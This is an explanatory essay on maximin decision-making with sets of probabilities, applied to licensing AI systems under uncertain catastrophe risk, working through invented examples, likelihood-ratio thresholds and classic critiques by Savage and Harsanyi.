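# Worst-Case Priors and the Value of Forecasts Under Maximin AI Policy

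## Deciding with a set of probabilities instead of one

Maximin is a rule for choosing under uncertainty that selects the option whose worst possible result is best. In AI policy, the rule applies most naturally to probabilities. A policymaker who cannot settle on one probability that AI causes a catastrophe can keep a range of them, work out how well each policy does on average under each probability, and pick the policy whose lowest average is highest. This is cautious, but a single very pessimistic probability in the range can determine the choice, and forecasts that would change other people's decisions may then make no difference. Whether this insensitivity to forecasts is a defect of the rule or a sensible demand for better evidence depends largely on which probabilities belong in the range and how informative the forecasts are.

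A *prior* is a probability that someone assigns before new evidence arrives. If a gambler thinks, before throwing a die, that it has a one in six chance of showing a four, the gambler's prior for a four is 1/6. An option's *expected payoff* under a prior is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. A ticket that pays $10 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing has an expected payoff of $2. The textbook advice for a decision-maker with one prior is to take the option with the highest expected payoff.

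### Why keep several probabilities of AI catastrophe

Past cases usually pin a probability down. Cyber intrusions happen often enough for analysts to collect statistics on them, whereas no AI system has yet caused the extinction or collapse of humanity, so nobody can count how often it happens. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, puts most of the uncertainty here down to ignorance rather than randomness, and illustrates the difference with a die. Someone has seen three of its six faces: one bears a star and two are blank. The chance of rolling a star is then at least 1/6 and at most 4/6, depending on the hidden faces. A person who has to name one number might say 1/3, on the assumption that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones, but the bare figure 1/3 gives a listener no clue how much of it is guesswork. (Lohn's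 own proposal is to report the two outer figures under the names Belief and Plausibility, with the warning that they need not bracket a probability once an analyst merges conflicting testimony. For the die they do.)

Experts' judgements have not converged on one probability. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it for eight weeks in 2023. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse so deep that world output or population stays tiny for a million years. At the start, the median was 0.10% among the sceptics and 25% among the concerned, a 250-fold difference. At the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants did not credit their changes of mind to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding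 does not seem to explain the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's case well.

Some individual estimates are higher. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, but adds "I'm not claiming precision". Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support such numbers, criticizing an estimate by Anthropic's head of alignment science, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The objection is fair, but if no data support 10%, none support 0.1% either. A policymaker who takes the objection seriously therefore has no reason to default to a low estimate.

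One reason not to average experts' probabilities is that the average can contradict something they all agree on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives an example in which two advisers agree that events X and Y are independent, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. Averaging their opinions yields 1/2 for each event and 5/18 for both together, which is more than the 1/4 that independence requires. Anyone who adopts the average must therefore treat X as evidence for Y, which both advisers deny.

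A single probability also does not show how much evidence supports it. Someone limited to one prior will probably assign 1/2 to heads both for a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses and for a coin that nobody has ever tossed. Someone who may keep several priors can assign 1/2 to the tested coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 to the untested one. Defenders of single probabilities correctly reply that the difference appears in how far each 1/2 moves after the next toss. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this does not explain why a person might reasonably prefer to bet on the tested coin now.

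A *credal set* is the set of all priors that a decision-maker takes seriously. For the half-seen die, it contains 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 and 4/6, one for each number of stars the hidden faces might have. It is often compared to a committee on which each member holds one complete set of probabilities and nobody has a casting vote. How to decide with a credal set is a separate question from whether the set is reasonable, for example whether the range for AI catastrophe should be as wide as 0.1% to 25%.

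### The maximin rule

With a credal set, each option has one expected payoff per prior, and the priors may favour different options. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* contrasts two ways of comparing options in that situation. One is unanimity, which allows choosing f over g only if f's expected payoff is at least as high as g's under every prior. Unanimity is hard to dispute but often gives no ranking. The other is maximin, which compares the lowest expected payoff of each option and so always produces a ranking.

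The standard source for maximin with a set of priors is *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986), which starts from a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg raised in 1961. Urn A holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B also holds 100 balls, red or black, in unknown proportion. A correct bet on the colour of one drawn ball wins $100. Many people are indifferent between betting on red and black in either urn, yet prefer any bet on urn A to any bet on urn B. No single prior fits those choices, because red and black from urn B would each need a probability below 1/2, and the two probabilities must add up to 1.

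A credal set fits them easily. If every mixture of balls in urn B is live, the worst-case prior for a bet on black is the one with no black balls, and the bet's lowest expected payoff is $0. A bet on red also scores $0, with a different worst-case prior, namely the one with no red balls. Either bet on urn A scores $50. (A *worst-case prior* is always the worst case for some particular option. There need not be one prior that is worst for everything.)

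What Gilboa and Schmeidler added was a proof that the rule follows from a list of conditions on preferences. Most of the list is standard, such as the requirement that preferences be complete and consistent. Two conditions do the distinctive work:

- *Certainty-independence.* Someone who prefers f to g still prefers f after diluting both options with the same share of the same sure payoff. The classical theory demands this for dilution with any option whatever, which is a stronger requirement.
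- *Uncertainty aversion.* Someone indifferent between f and g never regards a mixture of the two as worse than either. In urn B, tossing a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or black gives an even chance of $100 whatever the urn contains, so the mixture works as a hedge.

A person whose preferences meet all the conditions behaves as if ranking each option f by min E_p(f), its lowest expected payoff over all priors p in some closed and convex set. (A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its priors.) The preferences determine that set uniquely unless the person is indifferent between all options. Gilboa and Schmeidler published the final version, with the same theorem, in 1989.

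The theorem shows that maximin is a coherent way to choose, but not that a policymaker ought to accept uncertainty aversion. Nor can it be used to decide which priors to put in the set, because it derives the set from choices the person is already disposed to make. Gilboa and Schmeidler also connect the rule to earlier work by Abraham Wald, who in 1950 called minimising the greatest expected loss "a reasonable solution of the decision problem" when the experimenter has no prior or does not know it.

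### Learning with a credal set

Evidence bears on a hypothesis through its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Suppose a coin is either double-headed or fair. A double-headed coin always lands heads and a fair one does so half the time, so one head has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of "double-headed". Bayes' rule then takes a short form:

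posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The posterior is the probability after seeing the evidence. A prior of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. Seeing one head raises the odds to 2 to 1, which is a posterior of about 67%.

The standard way to update a credal set is *prior-by-prior updating*, which applies Bayes' rule to each prior separately and keeps all the results. If the credal set for "double-headed" runs from 10% to 50%, seeing one head raises the bottom to about 18% and the top to about 67%. A prior stays in the set even if the evidence was improbable under it. The only exception is a prior under which the evidence had probability zero, since Bayes' rule would then require dividing by zero.

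The *value of information* is how much better a decision-maker expects to do, by their own rule, with a piece of evidence than without it. Suppose a bet wins $1 if a coin is double-headed and loses $1 if it is fair. Someone with a single prior of 50% that the coin is double-headed expects to gain nothing on average, whether they bet or decline. If they can look at both sides of the coin first, they will bet only when they are sure to win, which gains them 50 cents on average, so the look is worth 50 cents. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, roughly, new information has positive expected value for anyone with a single prior.

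A maximin decision-maker does the same calculation using minimum expected payoffs. Under the credal set from 10% to 50%, the bet's lowest expected payoff is −80 cents (at 10%), so without a look they decline and get 0. The plan "look, then bet only on a double-headed coin" has an expected payoff of 10 cents at 10% and 50 cents at 50%. The minimum is 10 cents, so the look is worth 10 cents to them. Evidence can therefore have value under maximin, although few sources of evidence are as conclusive as looking at both sides of a coin.

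In the forecasting literature, Rosenberg and colleagues use "value of information" differently, to mean how much an answer would be expected to change a person's belief. Evidence can change beliefs a great deal and still have no value in the decision-theoretic sense if the person would act the same way whatever it turned out to be.

### An invented licensing case

The following case is made up, and its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic. A regulator must either license a new AI system or hold it back. Holding pays 0. Licensing pays +1 if the system is safe and −99 if it causes a catastrophe. If p is the probability of catastrophe, the expected payoff of licensing is

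(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−99) = 1 − 100p

Licensing and holding have the same expected payoff when 1 − 100p = 0, so the *action threshold* is p = 1%. Licensing has the higher expected payoff below this threshold, and holding does above it.

The regulator's credal set runs from 0.1% to 25%. These endpoints are the starting medians from Rosenberg and colleagues, used here only for scale, because their participants were estimating the risk from all AI up to 2100 and the regulator is assessing one system. The payoffs are also simplified. A loss of 99 is surely too small for human extinction, and a larger loss would push the threshold below 1%. Giving holding a payoff of 0 assumes that delay carries no dangers of its own, and counts the forgone benefit only by comparison with the +1. Still, a 1% threshold is not outlandish even by sceptical standards, as one of the sceptics in the 2023 study remarked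 that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected payoff of licensing | Expected payoff of holding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% (bottom of the credal set) | +0.9 | 0 |
| 0.5% | +0.5 | 0 |
| 1% (action threshold) | 0 | 0 |
| 25% (top of the credal set) | −24 | 0 |

A regulator with a single prior of 0.5% scores licensing at +0.5, above the 0 for holding, and grants the licence. A regulator who requires all the priors to agree gets no answer, because licensing is better at 0.1% and worse at 25%. The maximin regulator compares the lowest number in each column. The expected payoff of licensing falls as p rises, so its worst-case prior is the highest in the set, 25%, which gives a score of −24. Holding scores 0 under every prior, so the maximin regulator holds the system back.

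The exact top of the range matters little to that verdict. Licensing scores −19 if the top is the concerned group's final median of 20% instead of 25%, and −49 if it is Irving's 50%. The bottom of the range has no effect on the score, which would stay at −24 even if the sceptics cut their estimate to one in a billion.

Maximin also does not use the credence the regulator gives each camp. A regulator who blended the two endpoints into one prior would license as long as the 25% figure got less than about 3.6% of the weight, and the single prior of 0.5% amounts to giving it about 1.6%. Under maximin, licensing scores −24 as long as the 25% prior remains in the set, no matter how few people hold that view or how weak their reasons are. Licensing beats holding only when every prior in the set is below 1%.

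## The argument that forecasts are worth almost nothing

The maximin regulator in the licensing case holds the system back because the highest prior in its credal set is 25%, far above the 1% threshold. A forecast that the system is safe lowers every prior, but the decision changes only if the highest falls below 1%. Otherwise the forecast has no value. The argument is that very few forecasts are strong enough to change the decision, so forecasts are worth almost nothing to such a regulator.

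### How strong a reassuring forecast has to be

Suppose a forecaster announces that a system is safe. The likelihood ratio in favour of safety is

L = (probability of reassurance if the system is safe) / (probability of reassurance if it is not)

Bayes' rule then divides the odds of catastrophe by L. A prior of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and the 1% action threshold is odds of 1 to 99. The regulator therefore licenses after a reassuring forecast only if 1/3 divided by L is less than 1/99, which means that L must exceed 33. For any credal set and any threshold, the condition is

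L > (odds of the most pessimistic prior) / (odds of the action threshold)

Only the most pessimistic prior appears in the condition because Bayes' rule preserves the order of the priors. The highest prior gives the highest posterior, so if that posterior is below the threshold, all the others are too.

The table applies the condition to a 1% threshold. Its last column shows how much a perfect forecast is worth to a maximin regulator. A perfect forecast is reassuring for every safe system and for no catastrophic one.

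| Most pessimistic prior | Odds of catastrophe | L must exceed | Value of a perfect forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | 33 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 99 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 891 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 9,801 | 0.01 |
| 100% | infinite | no finite ratio is enough | 0 |

Five heads in a row favour a double-headed coin over a fair one by 32 to 1, just short of the 33 needed with a 25% prior. A 99% prior would require fourteen heads. The required ratio rises fastest at high priors, where small changes in probability are large changes in odds. Raising the most pessimistic prior from 90% to 99% multiplies the required ratio by eleven. The ratio also rises with the stakes. If the loss from a catastrophe were 9,999 instead of 99, the threshold would be 0.01% and a regulator with a 25% prior would need a ratio above 3,333.

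The closest published model, in Heyen, Goeschl and Wiesenfarth's *Risk Assessment under Ambiguity* (2015), contains the same condition. A maximin regulator must approve or refuse a new pesticide. Approval gains $500 million if the pesticide is harmless and loses $500 million if it is harmful, while refusal yields 0 either way. The regulator's priors for harm run from 3/8 to 5/8, and animal tests update each prior separately. Heyen and colleagues assume that a favourable test is strong enough to make even the most pessimistic prior favour approval, because otherwise information "trivially has no value". This assumption is mild with their numbers, since approval is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm is below 50%, and L therefore only has to exceed 5/3. The licensing regulator needs an L about twenty times as high. The assumption excludes tests too weak to change the decision, and it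 also excludes a regulator who treats every prior from 0 to 1 as live. Both exclusions are reasonable in a study of how much research a regulator will buy, but they leave out the situations in which forecasts are worthless.

### Two forecasts compared

Suppose the forecaster reassures with probability 0.9 if the system is safe and 0.1 if it is not, so that L is 9. Take first a regulator with a single prior of 5%. Without the forecast, licensing has an expected payoff of −4, so this regulator holds the system back and gets 0. A reassuring forecast lowers the 5% to about 0.6%, which is below the threshold. The plan "license only if the forecast is reassuring" has an expected payoff of

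0.95 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 99 = 0.855 − 0.495 = 0.36

and the forecast is therefore worth 0.36 to the single-prior regulator.

For the maximin regulator, the same reassurance lowers the top of the credal set from 25% to about 3.6%, which is still too high. Under the 25% prior, the plan has an expected payoff of

0.75 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.25 × 0.1 × 99 = 0.675 − 2.475 = −1.8

Ignoring the forecast and holding the system back pays 0, so the maximin regulator does that, and the forecast is worth 0.

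Now suppose a better forecaster, who also reassures about safe systems with probability 0.9 but about catastrophic ones with probability only 0.02. L is 45, which clears the bar of 33. Reassurance takes the 25% prior down to about 0.7%, and the plan has an expected payoff of

0.75 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.25 × 0.02 × 99 = 0.675 − 0.495 = 0.18

The plan does better under every lower prior, so 0.18 is its minimum, and the forecast is worth 0.18 to the maximin regulator. The two forecasters differ only in how often they would call a catastrophic system safe, which is 10 times in 100 for one and 2 times in 100 for the other. The forecast has value to this regulator only if that error rate is below about 2.7 in 100.

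In this case, a maximin regulator values forecasts exactly as a regulator with a single prior of 25% would. Any plan that ever grants a licence does worse as the probability of catastrophe rises, so its worst-case prior is always the highest in the set. A regulator who was simply convinced that the risk was 25% would reasonably ignore the weaker forecast too. In *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019), De Lara and Gossner prove that, for a single prior, information has value exactly when it has some chance of moving the prior out of the region in which the same action stays best. By that test, the weaker forecast is also worthless to a regulator with a single prior of 0.1%, who licenses anyway and would still do so after an alarm, which would raise the probability only to about 0.9%. The forecast has value for single priors between roughly 0.11% and 8.3%, a range that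 might include much reasonable opinion. The maximin regulator keeps all of those priors in the set but still gets nothing from the forecast, because none of them is the worst case.

### Zero value and nearly zero value

Talk of forecasts being "worthless" under maximin runs together situations that call for different remedies.

Some forecasts, like the one with a ratio of 9, are worth nothing because they are too weak, but more evidence of the same kind could still help. Suppose two forecasters each have error rates of 0.1, and their errors are independent. Two reassurances then have a combined ratio of 81, and under the 25% prior the plan "license only if both reassure" has an expected payoff of 0.75 × 0.81 − 0.25 × 0.01 × 99, or 0.36, so the two forecasts are worth 0.36 together. Five independent forecasts of this quality would clear even the bar of 9,801. Independence is a strong assumption,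 though. Forecasters who read the same papers and share the same blind spots will tend to be wrong about the same systems, and in the extreme case the second reassurance adds nothing to the first.

Radner and Stiglitz showed in 1984 that a little information can be worth nothing even when more would be worth something. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that this depends on the form the information takes. If a given amount of information can be provided in whatever form best suits the decision, even the first small amount has positive value, and this result extends to maximin decision-makers. In the licensing case, a 10% chance of running a perfect test is worth 0.075 to the maximin regulator, while the weaker forecast is worth 0 even when it is certain to arrive. This is so even though the 10% chance carries less information on average,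 as measured by entropy (a standard measure of uncertainty). A maximin regulator with a small research budget might therefore do better to spend it on a small chance of a decisive test than on a weak test that is sure to be run.

A forecast can clear the bar and still be worth little beforehand if the most pessimistic prior makes reassurance improbable. Even a perfect forecaster can reassure only if the system is safe, and the gain from a licence is then 1. So if the most pessimistic prior is p, no forecast can be worth more than 1 − p, as the last column of the table shows. With a top prior of 99%, a forecast that reassures with probability 0.9 about safe systems and 0.00005 about catastrophic ones has a ratio of 18,000, nearly double the bar, but is worth only about 0.004. If the reassurance does arrive, however, the regulator grants the licence. A regulator who judged such a forecast by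 its value beforehand might never commission it, and so might miss evidence that would change the decision.

This effect also appears in the pesticide model. Heyen and colleagues compare the maximin regulator with one who has a single prior of 1/2, and let each choose among animal tests of low, medium and high precision. The maximin regulator values the most precise tests at $176 million, while the single-prior regulator values them at $238 million. After allowing for costs, the maximin regulator chooses the low-precision tests and the single-prior regulator chooses the medium ones. They call the cause "research pessimism", meaning that the worst-case prior gives favourable results less probability, so paying to look for them seems less worthwhile. They conclude that a precautionary mandate can leave a regulator less informed, contrary to the common view that precaution leads to more science.

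Finally, for some credal sets, no forecast has any value. If the set contains a prior of 100%, a forecast with a finite likelihood ratio cannot lower it, because infinite odds divided by a finite number are still infinite. A perfect forecast has no value in advance either, because under that prior it is certain to be alarming. (If it reassured anyway, the regulator would license. The 100% prior gave that result a probability of zero, so it would drop out of the set, and every other prior would fall to zero.) Li and Zhou (2015), in *Blackwell's Informativeness Ranking with Uncertainty Averse Preferences*, note that all sources of information have the same value for someone whose only prior is certainty. In the licensing case, one such prior among many is enough to make every forecast worthless.

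The same happens if the set contains priors arbitrarily close to 100% but not 100% itself, such as every prior strictly between 0% and 100%. For any forecast with a finite ratio, some prior in the set is too high for the forecast to overcome. Under the usual definition, the distinction doesn't matter, because a credal set must be closed and so must contain 100% if it contains priors arbitrarily close to it. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), which applies credal sets to the regulation of AI models, uses that definition, as do Gilboa and Schmeidler in their theorem.

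Whether anyone should hold such a set depends on what kind of ignorance it represents. Sunstein, in *'We simply do not know'*, distinguishes bounded uncertainty, where an outcome's probability is known to lie between limits such as 10% and 20%, from pure uncertainty, where nobody can assign the outcome a probability. Under bounded uncertainty, the bar a forecast must clear is finite. A regulator who represents pure uncertainty about AI catastrophe by the set of all priors from 0 to 100% has decided, perhaps without noticing, that no forecast can be worth anything.

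Some advocates of maximin for AI come close to this position. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, describes maximin as choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome, and calls AI a prime example of a technology that warrants it. Comparing worst outcomes gives the same scores as using every possible prior, so licensing scores −99 as long as a catastrophe remains possible, however improbable it becomes. But Tokson applies the rule only where a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophic harm, and supports its use for AI with a survey in which most experts put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. On this approach, forecasts help to decide whether maximin applies, even if they have no influence once it does. This requires a threshold for "nontrivial", which maximin can't supply. *Decision Theory for Treatment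 Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2025) proves that in a large class of policy problems, a maximin decision-maker can do no better than ignore all data, not just forecasts.

### Alarming forecasts and doubtful forecasters

In the examples so far, only reassuring forecasts have had value. After an alarming forecast, the maximin regulator holds the system back, as it would have done without the forecast, and holding yields 0 however likely catastrophe has become. Likewise, in the pesticide model, the regulator gets 0 after an unfavourable or inconclusive test, since both lead to refusal.

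Alarms are useful to someone who would otherwise have granted the licence. The regulator with a single prior of 0.5% expects a payoff of 0.5 from licensing without a forecast. An alarm from the weaker forecast, with its ratio of 9, would raise that prior to about 4.3%, and the regulator would then refuse. Licensing only after reassurance has an expected payoff of about 0.85, so the forecast is worth about 0.35, all of it from refusing licences after an alarm. The maximin regulator would refuse whatever this forecast showed, and so has no reason to pay for a warning system unless a warning would allow some other action, such as strengthening defences against systems already in use.

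The examples also assume that the regulator knows the forecaster's error rates. Li and Zhou explicitly make the same assumption, treating a signal's reliability as objectively given even when the probabilities of the underlying states are ambiguous. This is natural in the examples they give. A firm that surveys customers at random can calculate how often a sample will mislead it, and an engineer can measure how often a communication channel loses a message. Nobody can measure how often a forecaster gives reassurance about AI systems that go on to cause a global catastrophe, because there are no past cases to score.

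If the error rates are also uncertain, a consistent maximin regulator applies the worst case to them too. Suppose the better forecaster's chance of wrongly reassuring about a catastrophic system could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.05. The likelihood ratio is then between 18 and 45, and the regulator has to use 18. That is below the required 33, so the value of the forecast drops from 0.18 to 0. The forecast has value only if every credible likelihood ratio meets the requirement, just as every prior has to end up below the threshold.

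Even a small doubt about a test's reliability can greatly reduce its value. Suppose a test is perfect when it works but has a 5% chance of being broken in a way that makes it call every system safe. It will then call a catastrophic system safe 5% of the time, and the ratio cannot exceed 20, however much the working version improves. For a regulator with a 25% prior, the chance of a broken test has to be below about 3%. With a 99% prior, it has to be below about 1 in 9,800, and few forecasters could show that their whole way of thinking about AI is that unlikely to be misguided. In practice, doubts about reliability may limit the value of forecasts more than the forecasts' stated confidence does.

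### Plans fixed in advance and choices made later

The calculations above score a whole plan, such as "license only if the forecast is reassuring", before the forecast arrives. Whitmeyer defines the value of information under maximin in the same way, as do Li and Zhou. They choose the plan with the highest worst-case expected payoff and assume that the decision-maker will carry it out. Li and Zhou prove that, under this assumption, a more informative source is never worth less to a maximin decision-maker than a less informative one.

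A regulator might instead wait for the forecast, update every prior and apply maximin afresh. The two methods can recommend different actions, because the prior that is worst for the whole plan need not be the worst after a particular result. Someone who expects to depart from their own best plan may do better without the evidence, and Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, give an example in which a maximin decision-maker pays to avoid it. The methods agree in the licensing case, because the 25% prior is the worst case for every plan that grants any licence and still gives the highest probability after any forecast. Li and Zhou also give a general condition, rectangularity, under which their result holds without commitment. It requires the credal set to include every way of combining live probabilities for the signals with a live posterior after each one. Hill (2013)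 argues that dynamic consistency is compatible with rules other than maximising expected payoff if the only contingencies that count are those the decision-maker actually foresees and plans for. Hill attributes much of the apparent conflict to theorists choosing the contingencies on the decision-maker's behalf.

### What the argument assumes

The arithmetic is not in dispute, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

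The argument assumes a particular credal set. If the most pessimistic prior were 8% instead of 25%, even the weaker forecast would have some value, though only about 0.04. The argument also assumes prior-by-prior updating, which revises the 25% prior but never drops it from the set, no matter how badly it has predicted the evidence. Someone could accept the original set and still hold that priors should be dropped if they predict the evidence badly enough.

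The decision rule is a third. If a regulator instead averaged the two endpoints, with about a fifth of the weight on the 25% prior, they would have a single prior of 5%, and the weaker forecast would be worth 0.36 to them.

The argument also assumes that the regulator has only two options, one of which yields the same whatever happens. Suppose the regulator could also grant a trial licence, which yields +0.2 if the system is safe and −2 if it is not. A trial is worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe is below about 9%, so a reassuring forecast needs a ratio of only 3.3 to justify one. The weaker forecast, worthless when the choice was between a full licence and none, is now worth 0.085 to the maximin regulator. This depends on a trial limiting the damage. If a catastrophic system could do as much harm in a trial as under a full licence, a forecast would need a higher ratio to justify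 a trial than to justify a full licence, because the regulator would be risking the same loss for a smaller gain.

With other sets of options, maximin regulators can value evidence more than single-prior regulators do. Heyen and colleagues also model the 2011 outbreak of toxic *E. coli* in Europe, when officials blamed Spanish cucumbers before concluding that the source was most likely German bean sprouts. In their simplified version, banning the right vegetable gains €500 million and banning the wrong one loses €500 million. Evidence against cucumbers is then as useful as evidence against sprouts, since either result points to a ban that would gain money. In this case the maximin regulator buys the most precise research, while the single-prior regulator buys research of medium precision.

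## The case that the result discredits maximin

Critics of maximin accept that forecasts can be worthless under the rule, and conclude that the rule is a bad one. The statistician L. J. Savage argued this in 1951, in a passage that Manski, in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, quotes. Savage called the rule "ultra-pessimistic" and complained that in some cases "no amount of relevant experimentation should deter the actor" from behaving as though completely ignorant. (Savage's name for the rule was minimax, because he counted losses instead of gains.)

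Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, gives the example of a person who is about to climb a ladder and wonders whether it is dangerously defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1 whatever its condition. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. The worst payoff is −1 with a new ladder and −10 with the old one, so maximin favours buying a new one, which may seem sensible. But now suppose that the owner can test the ladder for free. Any plan to use it after a good result does worse than −1 on average if the ladder is defective, because the test might be wrong. The owner therefore throws the ladder away however many tests it passes. (A test that could never pass a defective ladder would produce a tie between using it and replacing it, so Savage slightly overstates the point in saying that no observation could matter.)

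Another of Savage's examples, from Hodges and Lehmann, involves no danger. Someone watches many tosses of a coin and must name a number q between 0 and 1. The fine is (1 − q)² if the next toss is heads and q² if it is tails, so naming 1/2 guarantees a fine of 1/4. If the coin is fair, any other number leads to a higher fine on average. Since a fair coin can produce any sequence of tosses, a plan that names another number after even one sequence raises the average fine for a fair coin above 1/4, even if only slightly. The maximin choice is therefore 1/2, even after a thousand heads in a row.

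Savage proposed minimax regret as a remedy, which compares each option with the best one available in the same circumstances. The complaint about maximin is still current in medical statistics, where *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) calls the rule "intentionally ultra-conservative".

### A theorem about ignoring data

Montiel Olea and colleagues prove a general version of Savage's point. An official chooses between a status quo and a new policy after seeing some data. Let θ be the true state of the world, W(0, θ) the payoff of the status quo in that state, and W(1, θ) the payoff of the new policy. The advantage of the new policy is then

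U(θ) = W(1, θ) − W(0, θ)

The theorem assumes that U(θ) ≤ 0 in at least one state, and that

lowest W(0, θ) over all states = lowest W(0, θ) over states with U(θ) ≤ 0

If the status quo's worst payoff occurs in a state where the new policy does no better, then keeping the status quo whatever the data show is maximin-optimal.

The proof is short. Let d be the probability, between 0 and 1, with which a plan adopts the new policy after seeing the data. Its expected payoff in state θ is

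W(0, θ) + U(θ) × E(d)

where E(d) is the average of d over the data that state θ might produce. Consider only the states with U(θ) ≤ 0. In these, the second term is zero or negative, so the plan gets at most W(0, θ). The worst payoff of any plan is therefore no higher than the lowest W(0, θ) among these states. A plan that never adopts the new policy gets exactly W(0, θ) in every state, so its worst payoff is the lowest W(0, θ) overall. By assumption the two are equal, so no plan has a better worst case than never adopting.

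Montiel Olea and colleagues state this theorem for normally distributed data, but the proof does not depend on that assumption or on the amount of data. In their main example, an official has estimates of a policy's effect in several other countries, and the maximin plan is never to adopt it at home, however well it worked abroad.

In the licensing case, holding the system back is the status quo. Licensing it gives U = +1 if it is safe and U = −99 if it is catastrophic. Holding gives U = 0 in both states, so its lowest payoff overall equals its lowest payoff in the catastrophic state, which meets the condition. A regulator who compares options by their worst payoffs can therefore do no better than hold the system back, whatever the forecasts show.

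*Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) notes that Savage made the point only in passing, and that Manski proved a special case in 2004, in which the planner knows how well the status quo performs. Suppose an old treatment cures a known share α of patients and a new one cures an unknown share β. A plan that uses trial results to choose between them has an expected cure rate of

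α + (β − α) × E(d)

If the new treatment's cure rate, β, might be below the old treatment's rate, α, any plan that sometimes adopts the new treatment risks doing worse than α. Suppose the old treatment cures 50% of patients and the new one cures 990 out of 1,000 in a trial. The maximin planner stays with the old treatment, because that trial result would be extremely unlikely but still possible if the new treatment's true cure rate were 40%.

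### Why the set of priors matters

The theorem takes the worst case over states of the world, which in effect includes a 100% prior of catastrophe in the credal set. In the licensing case, the regulator's highest prior of catastrophe is only 25%, so the theorem does not contradict the earlier finding that a strong enough forecast has value. Under the 25% prior, licensing every system has a negative expected payoff, but licensing a system only when the better forecaster gives reassurance about it has a positive one, because most of the systems licensed this way are safe. The proof does not apply here because it requires that adopting the new policy more often can never help in the worst case.

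The ladder example also depends on the set of priors. The owner ignores every fallible test only if the set includes a prior of 100% for a defect. If the highest prior in the set is 50%, a test result with a likelihood ratio above 4.5 in favour of a sound ladder justifies using it. An owner who kept the full range of priors but averaged them into one could also learn from the test. The insensitivity Savage objected to therefore comes from the rule and the set together, and changing either one can remove it.

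Critics can reply that excluding the 100% prior is not always enough. Suppose each prior in the regulator's set gives every system of a certain type the same fixed chance of catastrophe, from 0.1% to 25%. The regulator can test 100 earlier systems of that type in containment, where a failure would be visible but harmless. If the chance is really 25%, the probability that all 100 pass is about 3 in 10 trillion. Yet under that prior, a plan to license the new system after 100 passes has an expected payoff slightly below 0, while holding pays 0. So the regulator holds, even though the plan would gain about 0.81 on average if the chance were 0.1%. The theorem applies here because the tests are evidence only about which chance is correct, and someone certain that the chance is 25% can't learn anything from them.

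But a prior of 25% need not involve that certainty. A regulator could instead give equal weight to a chance of 0.1% and a chance of 49.9%, which also makes the probability of catastrophe 25%. After 100 passes, the regulator's probability of catastrophe would fall to almost exactly 0.1%, well below the action threshold. We therefore can't tell from a pessimist's overall probability alone whether evidence could change it.

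One can also keep the full set and change how plans are scored. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* shows that a maximin planner can use data if plans are scored by a low percentile of their payoffs instead of the average, and if errors are rare enough. Suppose the regulator uses the fifth percentile. The better forecaster wrongly reassures about only 2% of catastrophic systems, so licensing after reassurance scores 0 in the catastrophic state, the same as holding. This scoring rule is not very attractive for catastrophic risks, since the score would still be 0 if the loss were 99 million instead of 99.

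### Letting a tiny chance of disaster decide

The economist Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, objects to maximin even where no experiment is involved. In his example, someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but the Chicago job requires a flight that might crash. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death and the worst outcome of staying is a poor job, so maximin favours staying, however safe flying is and however good the Chicago job is. By the same reasoning, nobody should ever cross a street or drive over a bridge. Harsanyi thinks the basic mistake is to make one's behaviour "wholly dependent on some highly unlikely unfavorable contingencies".

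This objection is convincing against comparing worst outcomes, but less so against comparing lowest expected payoffs over a credal set. Give the New York job a payoff of 0, the Chicago job 1 and death −100,000. If no prior in the set puts the chance of a fatal crash on the flight to Chicago above one in a million, the lowest expected payoff of the Chicago job is about 0.9, and a maximin decision-maker takes it. Statistics on air travel are good enough to rule out the priors that would make maximin reject the flight.

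A version of the objection still holds, because a single barely credible prior can decide the matter, much as the improbable crash did. Defenders can answer that anyone able to weight the priors by credibility could combine them into one and would not need maximin. That answer is fair for someone who has no such weights, but less persuasive for a regulator who has rough weights and ignores them.

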